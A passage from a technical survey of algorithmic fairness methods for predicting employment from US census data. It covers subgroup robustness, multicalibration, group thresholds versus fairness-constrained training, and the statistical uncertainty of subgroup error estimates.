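The broader evidence favours tuned tree ensembles. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. Some of the models were designed to protect groups, such as Group DRO, which trains a neural network to lower the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Ordinary tree ensembles matched or beat these methods on overall accuracy, on accuracy in the worst group and on the gap between groups. In the two cases where another method had higher worst-group accuracy, the difference was not statistically significant.

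Trees also took much less computing time to tune. On ACS income data, Gardner and colleagues ran 12,000 configurations of XGBoost in one day on a single processor, while 3,250 training runs of one of the robust neural network methods took 58 days of GPU time.

They suggest that trees probably do well on subgroups because they do well on this kind of data overall. Across their datasets and methods, overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87. But the robust methods all used neural networks, so, as they acknowledge, the study can't show whether trees did better because of the type of model or because the robust training objectives don't help.

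The study's ACS tasks were income and public health coverage, and it divided people into only four subgroups by race and sex. These groups are much larger than most of the 36 leaves in Deng and Hsu's division. The study is a good reason to include tuned boosted trees as a baseline for California employment, but it does not show how well the trees would do on a group as small as a few hundred Native men aged 60 or over.

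### Multicalibration

Some methods aim for accurate probabilities in every group rather than low error. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 70 percent chance of being employed, 70 percent are employed, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration requires this within every listed group as well. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017).

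Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, give a definition that covers weighted groups too. For ordinary groups, let g(x) be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let r run over the values that the model f can predict. The model is multicalibrated with error ε if, for every group,

Σ P(f(x) = r) × |E[g(x)(f(x) − y) | f(x) = r]| ≤ ε,

where E is an average over the people who receive prediction r.

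Suppose a test set of 1,000 people includes 100 Black women. The model gives half of these women a 40 percent probability and the other half an 80 percent probability:

| Prediction | Black women | Expected number employed | Actual number employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The totals match, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for this group, a weaker condition than multicalibration that requires only the group's average prediction to be right. But its predictions are off by ten percentage points at both levels. The multicalibration error is (5 + 5)/1,000 = 0.01, which is small because Black women are a tenth of the test set.

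Multicalibration does not guarantee accurate classification. A model that predicted the employment rate of each person's leaf would be multicalibrated for all 54 groups, but it would give everyone in a leaf the same label. Multi-group learning limits a group's error relative to the best model in a class, whereas multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual employment rates within each group.

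The original algorithm corrects a model after training. It looks for a group and a range of predictions where the average prediction differs from the share employed, shifts those predictions to close the gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. It normally uses records that the model was not trained on, which leaves fewer for training. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, the number of records that standard methods of this kind need grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε takes about sixteen times as much data.

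### Does it help on employment?

Two studies reach different conclusions about whether these corrections are worthwhile on census data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets. Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as logistic regression and random forests, tended to be well calibrated in each group. On ACS income, the only ACS task in the study, the corrections reduced the worst group's calibration error by at most 0.01 for logistic regression, random forests and simple neural networks. The corrections helped more when the original model was poorly calibrated. Across the five datasets, single decision trees and two other kinds of model almost always improved by 0.05 or more. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts all predictions with one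 rising curve and ignores groups, often did nearly as well.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) disputes this with results from 11 datasets, including a national employment dataset with 3.2 million records. Its method trains boosted trees to correct the original model's predictions, which the trees receive as an extra feature. It repeats this on the corrected predictions until the loss on separate validation data stops falling. The user names features such as age and race, and the trees find the groups that need correction.

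The table shows the employment results with logistic regression as the original model. The first column measures the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any listed group, so it grows with both the size of the miscalibration and the amount of data. The second column gives the largest calibration error in any of these groups, in percentage points, after smoothing over nearby predictions.

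| Method | Evidence of miscalibration | Worst group's calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45.5 | 5.0 points | 0.226 |
| Isotonic regression | 30.9 | 2.2 points | 0.207 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 14.4 | 1.1 points | 0.211 |
| Boosted trees of depth 2 | 12.7 | 1.5 points | 0.218 |
| MCGrad | 4.8 | 1.4 points | 0.151 |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Isotonic regression does far worse than MCGrad on the measure in the first column. In the second, which shows the measure Hansen and colleagues prefer, it achieves almost four-fifths of MCGrad's improvement, and the original algorithm does slightly better than MCGrad. But isotonic regression is less dependable elsewhere. It raised the worst group's error on the commuting task from 16.9 to 20.3 points.

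MCGrad also has a much lower log loss, so it improves the predictions in ways beyond calibration. As with MGL-Tree, some of this improvement may come from adding trees to a linear model. A comparison with boosted trees trained directly on the task would show how much of it does.

The results may not carry over to the standard employment task, because Tax and colleagues list 20 features instead of 16. The log loss suggests that the extra features make employment much easier to predict. A well-calibrated model's error rate is at most its log loss divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.386), so MCGrad's log loss of 0.151 implies an error rate of no more than about 11 percent. On the standard task, boosted trees have an error rate of about 21.5 percent for adults, or roughly 18 percent with children included. A better method alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The dataset's protected attributes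 include income and employment, so the extra features probably contain direct information about work.

### Data augmentation in ten states

Setting aside records for a correction is especially harmful to small groups. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) therefore tested whether artificial training examples could improve multicalibration instead. They predicted employment and income in the ten most populous states over four survey years, giving 40 datasets per task. They trained neural networks in 13 ways and measured fairness for up to 81 groups at a time.

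The artificial examples come from a method called Mixup, which blends two people into one. If x and x′ are their features and y and y′ their labels, the new example is

x″ = t × x + (1 − t) × x′ and y″ = t × y + (1 − t) × y′,

with a random t between 0 and 1. Blending an employed 30-year-old with a jobless 70-year-old at t = 0.75 gives a 40-year-old with a label of 0.75. This discourages the network from making abrupt changes in its predictions between similar people.

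Fair Mixup adds two steps to Mixup's blending of training examples, both meant to help minorities. It balances each batch between a minority group and everyone else, and it penalises differences between the two in the network's predictions. Halevy and colleagues found that Fair Mixup made both performance and fairness worse than ordinary training in nearly every experiment. Plain Mixup improved on ordinary training, especially when the list of groups included small ones, so the balancing and the penalty did the harm. Combined with a multicalibration correction, plain Mixup improved the study's joint measure of accuracy and multicalibration by up to 14.22 percent on average.

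The number of groups may be one reason for the harm. Fair Mixup was designed to protect one minority at a time, and it reduced multicalibration violations only when used that way. With dozens of overlapping groups, a batch balanced for one group can be badly unbalanced for another.

The study measures fairness by the largest gap between predicted and actual employment in any group and any tenth of the prediction scale. It does not reduce the gap in proportion to the group's size, so the earlier example with 100 Black women would give 0.1 instead of 0.01. Small groups therefore count fully, but random noise can also produce large gaps in them. Up to 55 of the groups each contain less than 0.25 percent of the population, which in California means fewer than about 950 records. If a fifth of those were test records, spread evenly over ten ranges of predictions, each range would have about 19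 people. With 19 people and a true employment rate of 50 percent, the observed rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfectly multicalibrated model would show large gaps in some of these ranges.

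## What happens when a method enforces equal rates between groups?

A method that enforces equal rates between groups usually loses some accuracy, because it has to change predictions that were the best available guesses. Preprocessing methods change the data before training, inprocessing methods change the training itself, and postprocessing methods change the decisions of a finished model. In the largest comparison on the employment task, no method did better than the simplest one, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group.

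### Before training: learning fair representations

Learning fair representations (LFR), the method in the 2013 paper that made UCI Adult popular, replaces each person's record with a blend of a few typical records called prototypes. Let dₖ be the distance between a person's features and prototype k. The person's share in that prototype is

mₖ = e^(−dₖ) / Σ e^(−dⱼ), with the sum over all prototypes j.

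Someone at distance 1 from a prototype aged 30 and distance 2 from a prototype aged 70 has shares of 73 and 27 percent, so the new record gives an age of about 41. The method chooses the prototypes to minimise

A_x × (reconstruction error) + A_y × (prediction error) + A_z × Σ |average mₖ in group a − average mₖ in group b|.

The first term keeps the new records close to the old ones, and the second keeps them useful for predicting the label. The third pushes the two groups towards the same average share in every prototype. Ding and colleagues used ten prototypes and weights of 0.1, 1 and 2.

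Equal average shares do not guarantee equal predictions. Suppose that everyone in group a is an even mix of the two prototypes, so all their new records have an age of 50, while half of group b match the younger prototype and half match the older one. The average shares are the same and the third term is zero. But a tree that labels only people between 40 and 60 as employed would predict that everyone in group a is employed and nobody in group b is.

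### During training: the reductions approach

The reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training runs with different example weights. To equalise true positive rates, it adds a penalty to the error:

error + λ × (true positive rate of group A − true positive rate of group B).

Let n be the number of training records, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of employed people in the two groups. Labelling an employed member of group A correctly lowers the error by 1/n but raises the penalty by λ/n_A. For an employed member of group B, it lowers both. Multiplying by n gives the weight that each person should have in training:

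- employed members of group A: 1 − λn/n_A
- employed members of group B: 1 + λn/n_B
- people without a job: 1

In a dataset of 10,000 records with 4,000 employed people in group A and 500 in group B, setting λ = 0.05 gives each employed person a weight of 0.875 in group A and 2 in group B. If a weight becomes negative, the method flips that person's label and uses the weight's absolute value.

The Exponentiated Gradient version fits a classifier with these weights, measures the remaining gap, adjusts λ accordingly and repeats. It then predicts by choosing at random among the fitted classifiers, so the same person can get different predictions on different runs. A simpler version, grid search, tries a fixed set of penalties and keeps the best result.

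### After training: a threshold for each group

Threshold adjustment changes only the score above which the model labels someone employed. In the next example, the scores are calibrated in both groups.

| Group | Score | People | Employed | Not employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| A | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A | 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| B | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| B | 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
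| B | 8% | 250 | 20 | 230 |

With a threshold of 50 percent for everyone, the classifier correctly identifies 540 of the 600 employed people in group A (90 percent) but only 160 of 200 in group B (80 percent). Lowering group B's threshold to 35 percent means that the 50 people with a score of 40 percent are also classified as employed. Twenty of them have jobs, so group B's true positive rate rises to 180/200, or 90 percent. The change corrects 20 errors but adds 30, so the total rises by ten.

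| Rule | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50% for everyone | 90%, 80% | 20%, 13.3% | 200 | 85.7% |
| Threshold of 35% for group B | 90%, 90% | 20%, 23.3% | 210 | 85.0% |
| Exact equalized odds | 90%, 90% | 23.3%, 23.3% | 220 | 84.3% |
| Gaps of at most five points in both rates | 90%, 85% | 20%, 18.3% | 205 | 85.4% |

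Equal opportunity therefore reduces accuracy by 0.7 points. Lowering group A's rate to 80 percent instead would have added about 53 mistakes, because the classifier would have had to label people who almost certainly had jobs as not employed.

Exact equalized odds adds more mistakes because the false positive rates must match too. No threshold gives group B a true positive rate of 90 percent with a false positive rate below 23.3 percent, so the solution with the fewest mistakes makes group A's predictions worse. For example, the classifier could randomly choose one in 21 members of group A, ignore their scores, and label each of them employed with a probability of 90 percent. This adds ten mistakes in group A and doesn't improve the predictions for group B.

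A tolerance of five points avoids most of this loss. The classifier then has to label only half of the 50 borderline people in group B as employed, and it can leave its predictions for group A unchanged. Any comparison between methods therefore depends on how large a gap each one leaves.

### The first results on census data

Ding and colleagues applied all three methods to boosted trees in every state. They ran the experiment on employment as well as income, but published the employment results only as charts. For income they also give national figures for two of the methods, including the demographic parity gap between White and Black people:

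| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| With LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points |
| With group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points |

LFR lost more accuracy than threshold adjustment and barely reduced the gap. Its settings came from a tutorial on UCI Adult, so better tuning might have helped. But Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat threshold adjustment on any of their datasets if it was applied to the best available unconstrained classifier.

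### Comparing methods by unprocessing them

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested that conjecture on all five tasks. Hardt had helped invent threshold adjustment and create the tasks, so he was not a neutral judge, but the code and the results for every model are public.

Cruz and Hardt identified two problems with earlier comparisons. Researchers usually set thresholds to achieve exact equality, while competing methods left a gap between groups and so kept more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They solved the second with a step they call unprocessing, which keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness but chooses new group thresholds to minimise mistakes, with no limit on the gap.

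Some invented figures show how unprocessing works:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 83% | 12 points |
| Fairness-trained model | 80% | 3 points |
| Fairness-trained model, unprocessed | 82% | 11 points |
| Ordinary model with group thresholds | 81% | 3 points |

In the first two rows, one model is more accurate and the other has a smaller gap, so these rows do not show which is better. Unprocessing shows that the ordinary model's scores are better by one point. The ordinary model also outperforms the fairness-trained model when its thresholds are set to leave the same three-point gap.

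Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary models (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. These included LFR, both versions of the reductions approach, and the correlation remover, a preprocessing method that subtracts from each feature the part that a linear model can predict from group membership. Not every method works with every model, so there were 20 combinations, including the four models on their own. Each experiment trained every combination with 50 random settings, for 1,000 models. They ran one experiment on each census task with four race groups, another on each task with only White and Black people, and one on medical survey data, for a total of 11 experiments and 11,000 models.

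In each experiment, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one that was most accurate on validation data, and applied thresholds to its scores for a range of permitted gaps. The gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. On every task, including employment, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every gap size, within the 95 percent confidence intervals.

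The best employment model used boosted trees trained on data from the correlation remover, a fairness method, and was 83.1 percent accurate. Its advantage was probably tiny, because a second chart shows a grid search model as the best, with the same accuracy.

When Cruz and Hardt included only White and Black people, even the unconstrained employment model had a gap below one percentage point. Almost any method would appear to succeed in that setting, and they advise against using the task with only those two groups. Ding and colleagues compared the same two groups, but on demographic parity.

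Thresholds were also much faster to compute. Finding them usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, while the reductions methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

However, the experiments divided people only by race, into at most four groups. Thresholds for the 36 leaf groups would be much less reliable. If a third of the roughly 81 Native men aged 60 or over in a test set had jobs, changing the prediction for one of those employed men would move the group's true positive rate by about four percentage points. Thresholds that equalised the rates on validation data could therefore easily leave gaps on new data.

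### Why are thresholds hard to beat?

Let r be the true probability that a person with certain features and a certain group membership has a job. Among people in the same group with the same r, nothing in the data helps tell who is employed, so a classifier that labels only some of them employed does no better than choosing at random. Every method therefore, in effect, sets the share of people labeled employed at each value of r in each group.

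Suppose a method labels ten people with r = 0.4 as employed and ten people from the same group with r = 0.6 as not employed. On average, four of the ten people it labels as employed have jobs and six do not. Swapping the two sets' labels would reverse those numbers, raising the group's true positive rate and lowering its false positive rate. Repeating such swaps until none are left produces a threshold on r. If a constraint requires a group's rates to be worse than this, random labels can make them worse, as in the example of exact equalized odds. Thresholds on r, with some randomness if necessary, can therefore achieve any rates that another method achieves in each group.

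Real models only estimate r. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed in 2016 that using an estimated score loses little accuracy when the estimate is close to r. Cruz and Hardt think boosted trees estimate r closely on these census tasks, which would explain their results.

Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model for the same reason. If scores are calibrated in every group and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a 50 percent threshold gives the fewest mistakes in every group. The groups need different thresholds only when a method constrains their rates.

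### When does the argument fail?

Threshold adjustment requires the group of every person it makes a prediction about. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) points out that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. These problems don't show up in the employment task because every record includes race and sex. Using different thresholds for different groups may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

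Without group membership, the classifier has to use the same threshold for everyone. In the earlier example, a common threshold of 35 percent would raise the true positive rate to 96.7 percent in group A and 90 percent in group B. This would leave a gap of 6.7 points and produce 230 mistakes, while separate thresholds would eliminate the gap with 210 mistakes. A method that uses group membership only during training could do better than the common threshold, because it can learn scores that suit a single threshold.

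Thresholds can also fail when the model is too simple. Suppose a model can use only one feature, and two groups of equal size have employment rates of 80 and 20 percent. Group membership alone predicts employment with 80 percent accuracy. In each group, another feature correctly classifies 79 percent of employed people and 79 percent of people without jobs.

Ordinary training produces a model that uses only group membership, so everyone in a group gets the same score. Thresholds can then equalise the true positive rates only by assigning labels without regard to who has a job, which lowers accuracy to 50 percent. A method that accounted for fairness during training would use the other feature and keep 79 percent accuracy with equal rates. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that researchers have constructed counterexamples of this kind, but none of their 11 experiments produced one.

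A score is also more likely to be far from r when there is little data. The medical survey in their study had about 49,000 records, and its results had the widest confidence intervals. The argument is also weaker for logistic regression than for boosted trees, because a straight line in age misses some of the information the features carry about employment.

### Do the rankings depend on the groups?

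Defrance and colleagues compared ten fairness methods under different definitions of the groups. A binary definition has one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. A parallel definition compares groups within one attribute at a time, such as men with women and then one race with another. An intersectional definition compares every combination of attributes. They measured unfairness as the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, so a group with a 40 percent rate of positive predictions has a violation of 0.2 when the overall rate is 50 percent.

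The printed results are for the public health insurance task. An ordinary neural network had a demographic parity violation of 0.046 under the binary definition, 0.17 under the parallel one and 0.48 under the intersectional one. The same predictions looked about ten times as unfair under the intersectional definition as under the binary one.

The ranking of the methods changed as well. Label flipping, which changes some of the training labels, was among the best methods with two groups. It met all three of the study's limits on the violation without any loss of performance. With the parallel definition, it met none of them at any strength tested.

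The type of output mattered just as much. When Defrance and colleagues evaluated yes-or-no decisions with the parallel definition, Cruz and Hardt's threshold method was 77.5 percent accurate under the strictest limit, compared with 78.8 percent for the ordinary network. Exponentiated Gradient was 49.6 percent accurate, and the other eight methods did not meet the limit. But the threshold method did badly when the study evaluated scores, because it turns scores into decisions and loses the order of people on the same side of a threshold. An agency that wants to give a caseworker a probability would need a different method.

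For employment, the study's attributes are sex, age, marital status, race and disability. Even with two values each, these make 32 intersections. A small gap for one binary attribute is therefore weak evidence of how a method would rank on the full set of intersections.

Accuracy depends on which labels count as correct. Defrance and colleagues also used data on 856 students. The data included people's guesses about who would succeed at school, as well as the actual outcomes. They trained models on the guesses. Making the predictions fairer lowered accuracy measured against the guesses but raised it measured against the outcomes. A similar reversal seems less likely for employment, where the label comes mostly from people's answers about their own work.

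### Equal rates and equal treatment

Two groups can have equal rates for different reasons. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) propose an audit of how a model reaches its predictions. It uses Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. A feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

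Suppose the average prediction is 50 percent. For one person, education adds 20 points and age subtracts 10. For another, education subtracts 10 and age adds 20. Both predictions are 60 percent. If everyone in one group were like the first person and everyone in another were like the second, demographic parity would hold, but the contributions would reveal each person's group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis that includes the audit, argues that standard measures do not detect this kind of cancellation.

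The audit trains a second model, the inspector, to guess a person's race from the feature contributions, leaving out the contribution of race itself. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is pure chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Mougan and colleagues applied the audit to boosted trees that predict employment in California's 2014 data:

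| Groups compared | Distance between predictions | Inspector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Some other race, Black | 0.036 | 0.744 |
| Asian, some other race | 0.066 | 0.711 |
| White, some other race | 0.019 | 0.695 |
| Some other race, two or more races | 0.083 | 0.683 |
| Black, two or more races | 0.048 | 0.678 |
| Asian, two or more races | 0.145 | 0.671 |
| Asian, Black | 0.106 | 0.655 |
| White, two or more races | 0.095 | 0.651 |
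| White, Black | 0.049 | 0.619 |

The distances behave like differences in the share of each group predicted to be employed. They fit closely on a single line that runs from Asian people to White people, people of some other race, Black people and people of two or more races. The rough shares who worked during the year, calculated earlier from Deng and Hsu's counts, follow the same order. Because the group of people of two or more races includes many children, closing its gap would partly mean correcting for age.

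The inspector's scores follow a different pattern. White people and people of some other race have the smallest distance, about two percentage points, but the inspector separates them better than most other pairs. A method that enforced demographic parity would change little for this pair, even though the features contribute differently in the two groups. Citizenship was one of the features that contributed most to the difference between Asian and Black people.

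"Unequal treatment" is a strong name for this result, because the inspector can flag a model that ignores race and gives identical predictions to people with identical features. If such a model uses citizenship, and more Asian than Black people are naturalised citizens, the contributions of citizenship to its predictions will differ between the groups. The audit shows which features link race to the predictions, but it does not show that the model treats similar people differently.

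Group thresholds treat similar people differently. In the earlier example, someone with a score of 40 percent is labelled employed if they are in group B but not employed if they are in group A. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether fairness means equal error rates or the same rule for everyone.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables, often artificial ones, so that it can predict outcomes in a new table from labelled example rows without further training. Methods such as Exponentiated Gradient are hard to apply to these models because the user does not train the network on the new task.

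Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tried changing the example rows instead. One of their methods was the correlation remover. To test whether it hid the protected attribute, they asked two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, to predict that attribute from the other features of the employment task:

| Data | TabPFN's accuracy | TabICL's accuracy |
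|---|---|---|
| Original features | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Correlation removed from examples and test records | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation removed from examples only | 52.6% | 53.7% |

The correlation remover was meant to hide the attribute but revealed it completely. It subtracts an amount that depends on the person's group, so an education code of 21 might stay at 21 for men and become 20.7 for women. Since the original codes are whole numbers, the decimal reveals the person's sex. Leaving the test records unchanged keeps this leak out of them, and this version made predictions fairer on the income task. The leak may also help explain why boosted trees with the correlation remover did so well on employment in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, since the method may not have removed much information.

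Kenfack and colleagues had more success choosing examples whose protected attribute was hard to predict. On UCI Adult, this reduced TabPFN's demographic parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 points, but accuracy fell from 85.7 to 82.1 percent. Balancing the number of examples from each group made little difference across their eight datasets, which suggests that unequal representation was not the main cause of the gaps.

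*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, from a team that includes the same three researchers, builds fairness into the original training. The network has a shared part and two outputs, one that predicts the label and one that predicts the protected attribute. The second output tries to predict the attribute as well as it can, but the shared part learns to minimise

(loss on the label) − λ × (loss on the protected attribute),

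so it tries to make the attribute hard to predict. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute. The user marks the protected attribute in the example rows, but the model does not need it for the people whose labels it predicts.

Of the study's 120 census tasks, 24 concern employment, with sex, age or race as the protected attribute in each of eight states. Averaged over all 120 tasks, the method improved the fairness measures by 32 to 75 percent and lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 percent compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model. These averages do not show how much it helped on employment. The fair model also uses a smaller network design than the strongest ordinary models, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

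If a person's group is known at prediction time, using a more accurate ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group would be a strong alternative to fair pretraining. The case for fair pretraining is stronger when the group is unknown or the law forbids using it.

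## Would the same gaps appear in another sample, state or year?

A new sample of Californians would very probably show the same gap in error between men and women, but it could easily show a different worst leaf group. The file has almost 190,000 people of each sex and only a few hundred in some leaves, so chance affects the results for small groups much more. In another state or year, the population differs as well as the sample, so a gap can grow, shrink or reverse for reasons other than chance.

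### How precise is a subgroup's error rate?

If a classifier's true error rate in a group is e and the test set has n members of that group, the standard error of the measured rate is about √(e(1 − e)/n). The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. About 95 of 100 such test sets would give a measured rate within that margin of the true rate.

An average Native leaf has 589 records in California, and a 20 percent test set holds about 118 of them. With an error rate of 20 percent, the margin is

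1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 118) = 0.072,

or 7.2 percentage points. A measured error of 20 percent is therefore compatible with true rates from about 13 to 27 percent. The margins for the other race groups are smaller:

| Race group | Test records in an average leaf | Margin at 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7,708 | 0.9 points |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,938 | 1.8 points |
| Some other race | 1,544 | 2.0 points |
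| Black | 628 | 3.1 points |
| Two or more races | 599 | 3.2 points |
| Native | 118 | 7.2 points |

The margin for a gap between two leaves is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For a Native leaf and a White one, that is √(7.2² + 0.9²), or 7.3 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the Native leaf, so adding White records would barely make the comparison more precise.

True positive rates are even less certain, because they are calculated only from employed people. If a third of the roughly 81 Native men aged 60 or over in a test set have jobs, a true positive rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of 15 points.

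The formula is also unreliable when mistakes are rare. If the classifier gets all 81 of these men right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the classifier could still make mistakes on other men in this group. Ding and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals for accuracy, which avoid this by including every error rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For no mistakes among 81 people, the interval runs from 0 to 4.5 percent.

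Because the survey samples whole households, the true margins are probably somewhat wider.

### Why is the worst gap usually too large?

Researchers often report the error of the worst group. The largest of 36 measured errors tends to exceed that group's true error, because choosing the largest favours groups whose error in the test set was high by chance.

If the classifier had a true error of 20 percent in all 36 leaves, and each leaf had the average size for its race group, random noise alone would give the worst leaf a measured error of about 25 percent on average and the best leaf about 15 percent. The measured gap would be about ten points even though there was no true gap. The worst leaf would be a Native one more than three-quarters of the time, because those leaves are the smallest and their measured errors vary the most.

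One remedy is to widen the margins to allow for 36 comparisons. With a multiplier of 3.2 instead of 1.96, the chance that all 36 intervals contain the true rates is at least about 95 percent. The margin for an average Native leaf then grows from 7.2 to 11.8 points, and few differences involving such a leaf would stand out.

One could also pick the worst leaf with one set of people and measure its error with another. Splitting the test set in half would leave only 59 people in an average Native leaf, but the other annual files allow a better check. The survey selects an address at most once in five years, so the files for 2014 to 2018 consist almost entirely of different households. A leaf that is the worst in 2018 only by chance should have an ordinary error in 2017.

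A researcher can also pull each measured error towards the average. Let s be a leaf's standard error and τ the standard deviation of the true error rates across leaves. The adjusted estimate is

average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (measured error − average).

With τ at three points, the adjustment keeps 40 percent of an average Native leaf's distance from the mean error, so a measured error of 30 percent becomes 24 percent when the mean is 20. For an average White leaf, it keeps 98 percent. The adjustment is only as good as the estimate of τ, and it will understate a small group's error if the classifier really is much worse for that group than for all the others.

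### Repeated splits of the same file

Many studies repeat an experiment on several random splits and report the spread of the results. Deng and Hsu used ten splits for their comparison of subgroup methods. Repeating the splits guards against an unlucky one, but it doesn't measure how different another sample of Californians would be, because every split reuses the same records.

Take the average Native leaf again. Its measured error varies between splits with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, if the classifier's predictions are stable. Treating ten splits as independent samples gives the average error a margin of about 2.0 points, and 100 splits give 0.6. But after 100 splits, the researcher has only measured the error on the same 589 people very thoroughly. As an estimate of the error among all Native Californians in that leaf, the result has a margin of at least

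1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 589) = 0.032,

or 3.2 points, however many splits the researcher adds. Only more people can reduce it. Pooling the five annual files would cut it to about 1.4 points, at the price of averaging over any changes between 2014 and 2018.

### The order of the training data

Some classifiers give different results even when the records and the split stay the same. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, comparing results for men and women in neural networks trained on California's 2018 employment and income data.

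Their network had one hidden layer of 64 units. Training started from random weights and adjusted them after each batch of 128 records. It ran for 300 epochs, or full passes through the training records, and the software shuffled the records before each one. Each epoch of the employment task had about 2,070 batches.

Ganesh and colleagues measured unfairness as the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. If the true positive rates of men and women differ by 4 points and their false positive rates by 10, the score is 7.

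To find the source of the randomness, they trained 50 networks with different starting weights but the same data orders, and another 50 with the same starting weights but different data orders. They recorded each network's fairness score after every epoch from 100 to 300, by which time accuracy had settled. They then calculated how closely each pair of networks' scores rose and fell together.

For employment, the average correlation was 0.89 when the networks saw the records in the same order and 0.01 when they shared only the starting weights. For income, it was 0.94 and 0.04. The fairness score at any moment therefore depended mostly on the order of the records and hardly at all on the starting weights.

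The last few batches of training data had the most influence on the fairness scores. In an experiment on income, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved versions of the network from many points in training and gave them all the same final batches. The versions' fairness scores converged within one epoch, regardless of their earlier training. Changing the mix of people in the final batches also shifted accuracy from one group to another, but had little effect on overall accuracy except at extreme mixes. Predictions changed most often for the combination of sex and label with the fewest training records. Ganesh and colleagues report similar patterns on employment.

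A fairness score from one run of a neural network therefore depends partly on when training happened to stop. If each method's gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two methods, each run once, has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so an apparent improvement of three points could easily be chance. Any comparison of fairness methods that uses neural networks, including the ten-state multicalibration study, has this problem unless it averages over enough runs.

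Evaluating the last 50 epochs of a single run could estimate the variation in scores about as well as running the network 50 times, with a fiftieth of the computation. On the income task, the scores from 200 separate runs had almost the same distribution as the scores from 200 epochs of one run.

The shortcut also makes it tempting to report the epoch with the smallest gap. Ganesh and colleagues recorded the best score among many saved versions, all evaluated on the test set. That is fine for studying how good a lucky model can look, but the score is too optimistic an estimate for new people, just as the error of the worst leaf is too pessimistic.

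The correlations do not measure how large the swings are. They also do not apply to the usual baseline, logistic regression, which reaches the same optimum whatever the order of the records. Ganesh and colleagues kept the same people in the training and test sets throughout, so their experiments do not capture the variation that a new sample would bring.

### Disagreement between models trained on resampled data

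In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues varied the training records instead. They used bootstrapping, which imitates a new sample by drawing records at random, with replacement, from the training set until the new set is the same size. Some people appear several times and others not at all.

They trained 101 models on such resampled sets and applied them all to the same test set. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree. If B₀ models predict "not employed" and B₁ predict "employed", with B models in total, it is

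1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

If 100 of the 101 models make the same prediction for someone, self-consistency is 0.98. If they split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, and the person's prediction depends on which model a researcher trained. Self-consistency does not depend on the true label, so it can be perfect even when every model is wrong.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the 101 models by majority vote and withheld the prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning that fewer than 87 of the models agreed. In a second version, each voter was an ensemble of 15 models, which made the votes steadier and left fewer people without a prediction.

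They ran both versions on California's 2018 employment data with five random splits, grouping people by sex and then as White or non-White. They list 14 features, two fewer than the usual 16, which fits their statement that the models did not use the protected attributes. The table gives errors by sex for the ordinary models and the first ensemble. The ensemble's errors cover only the people for whom it made a prediction.

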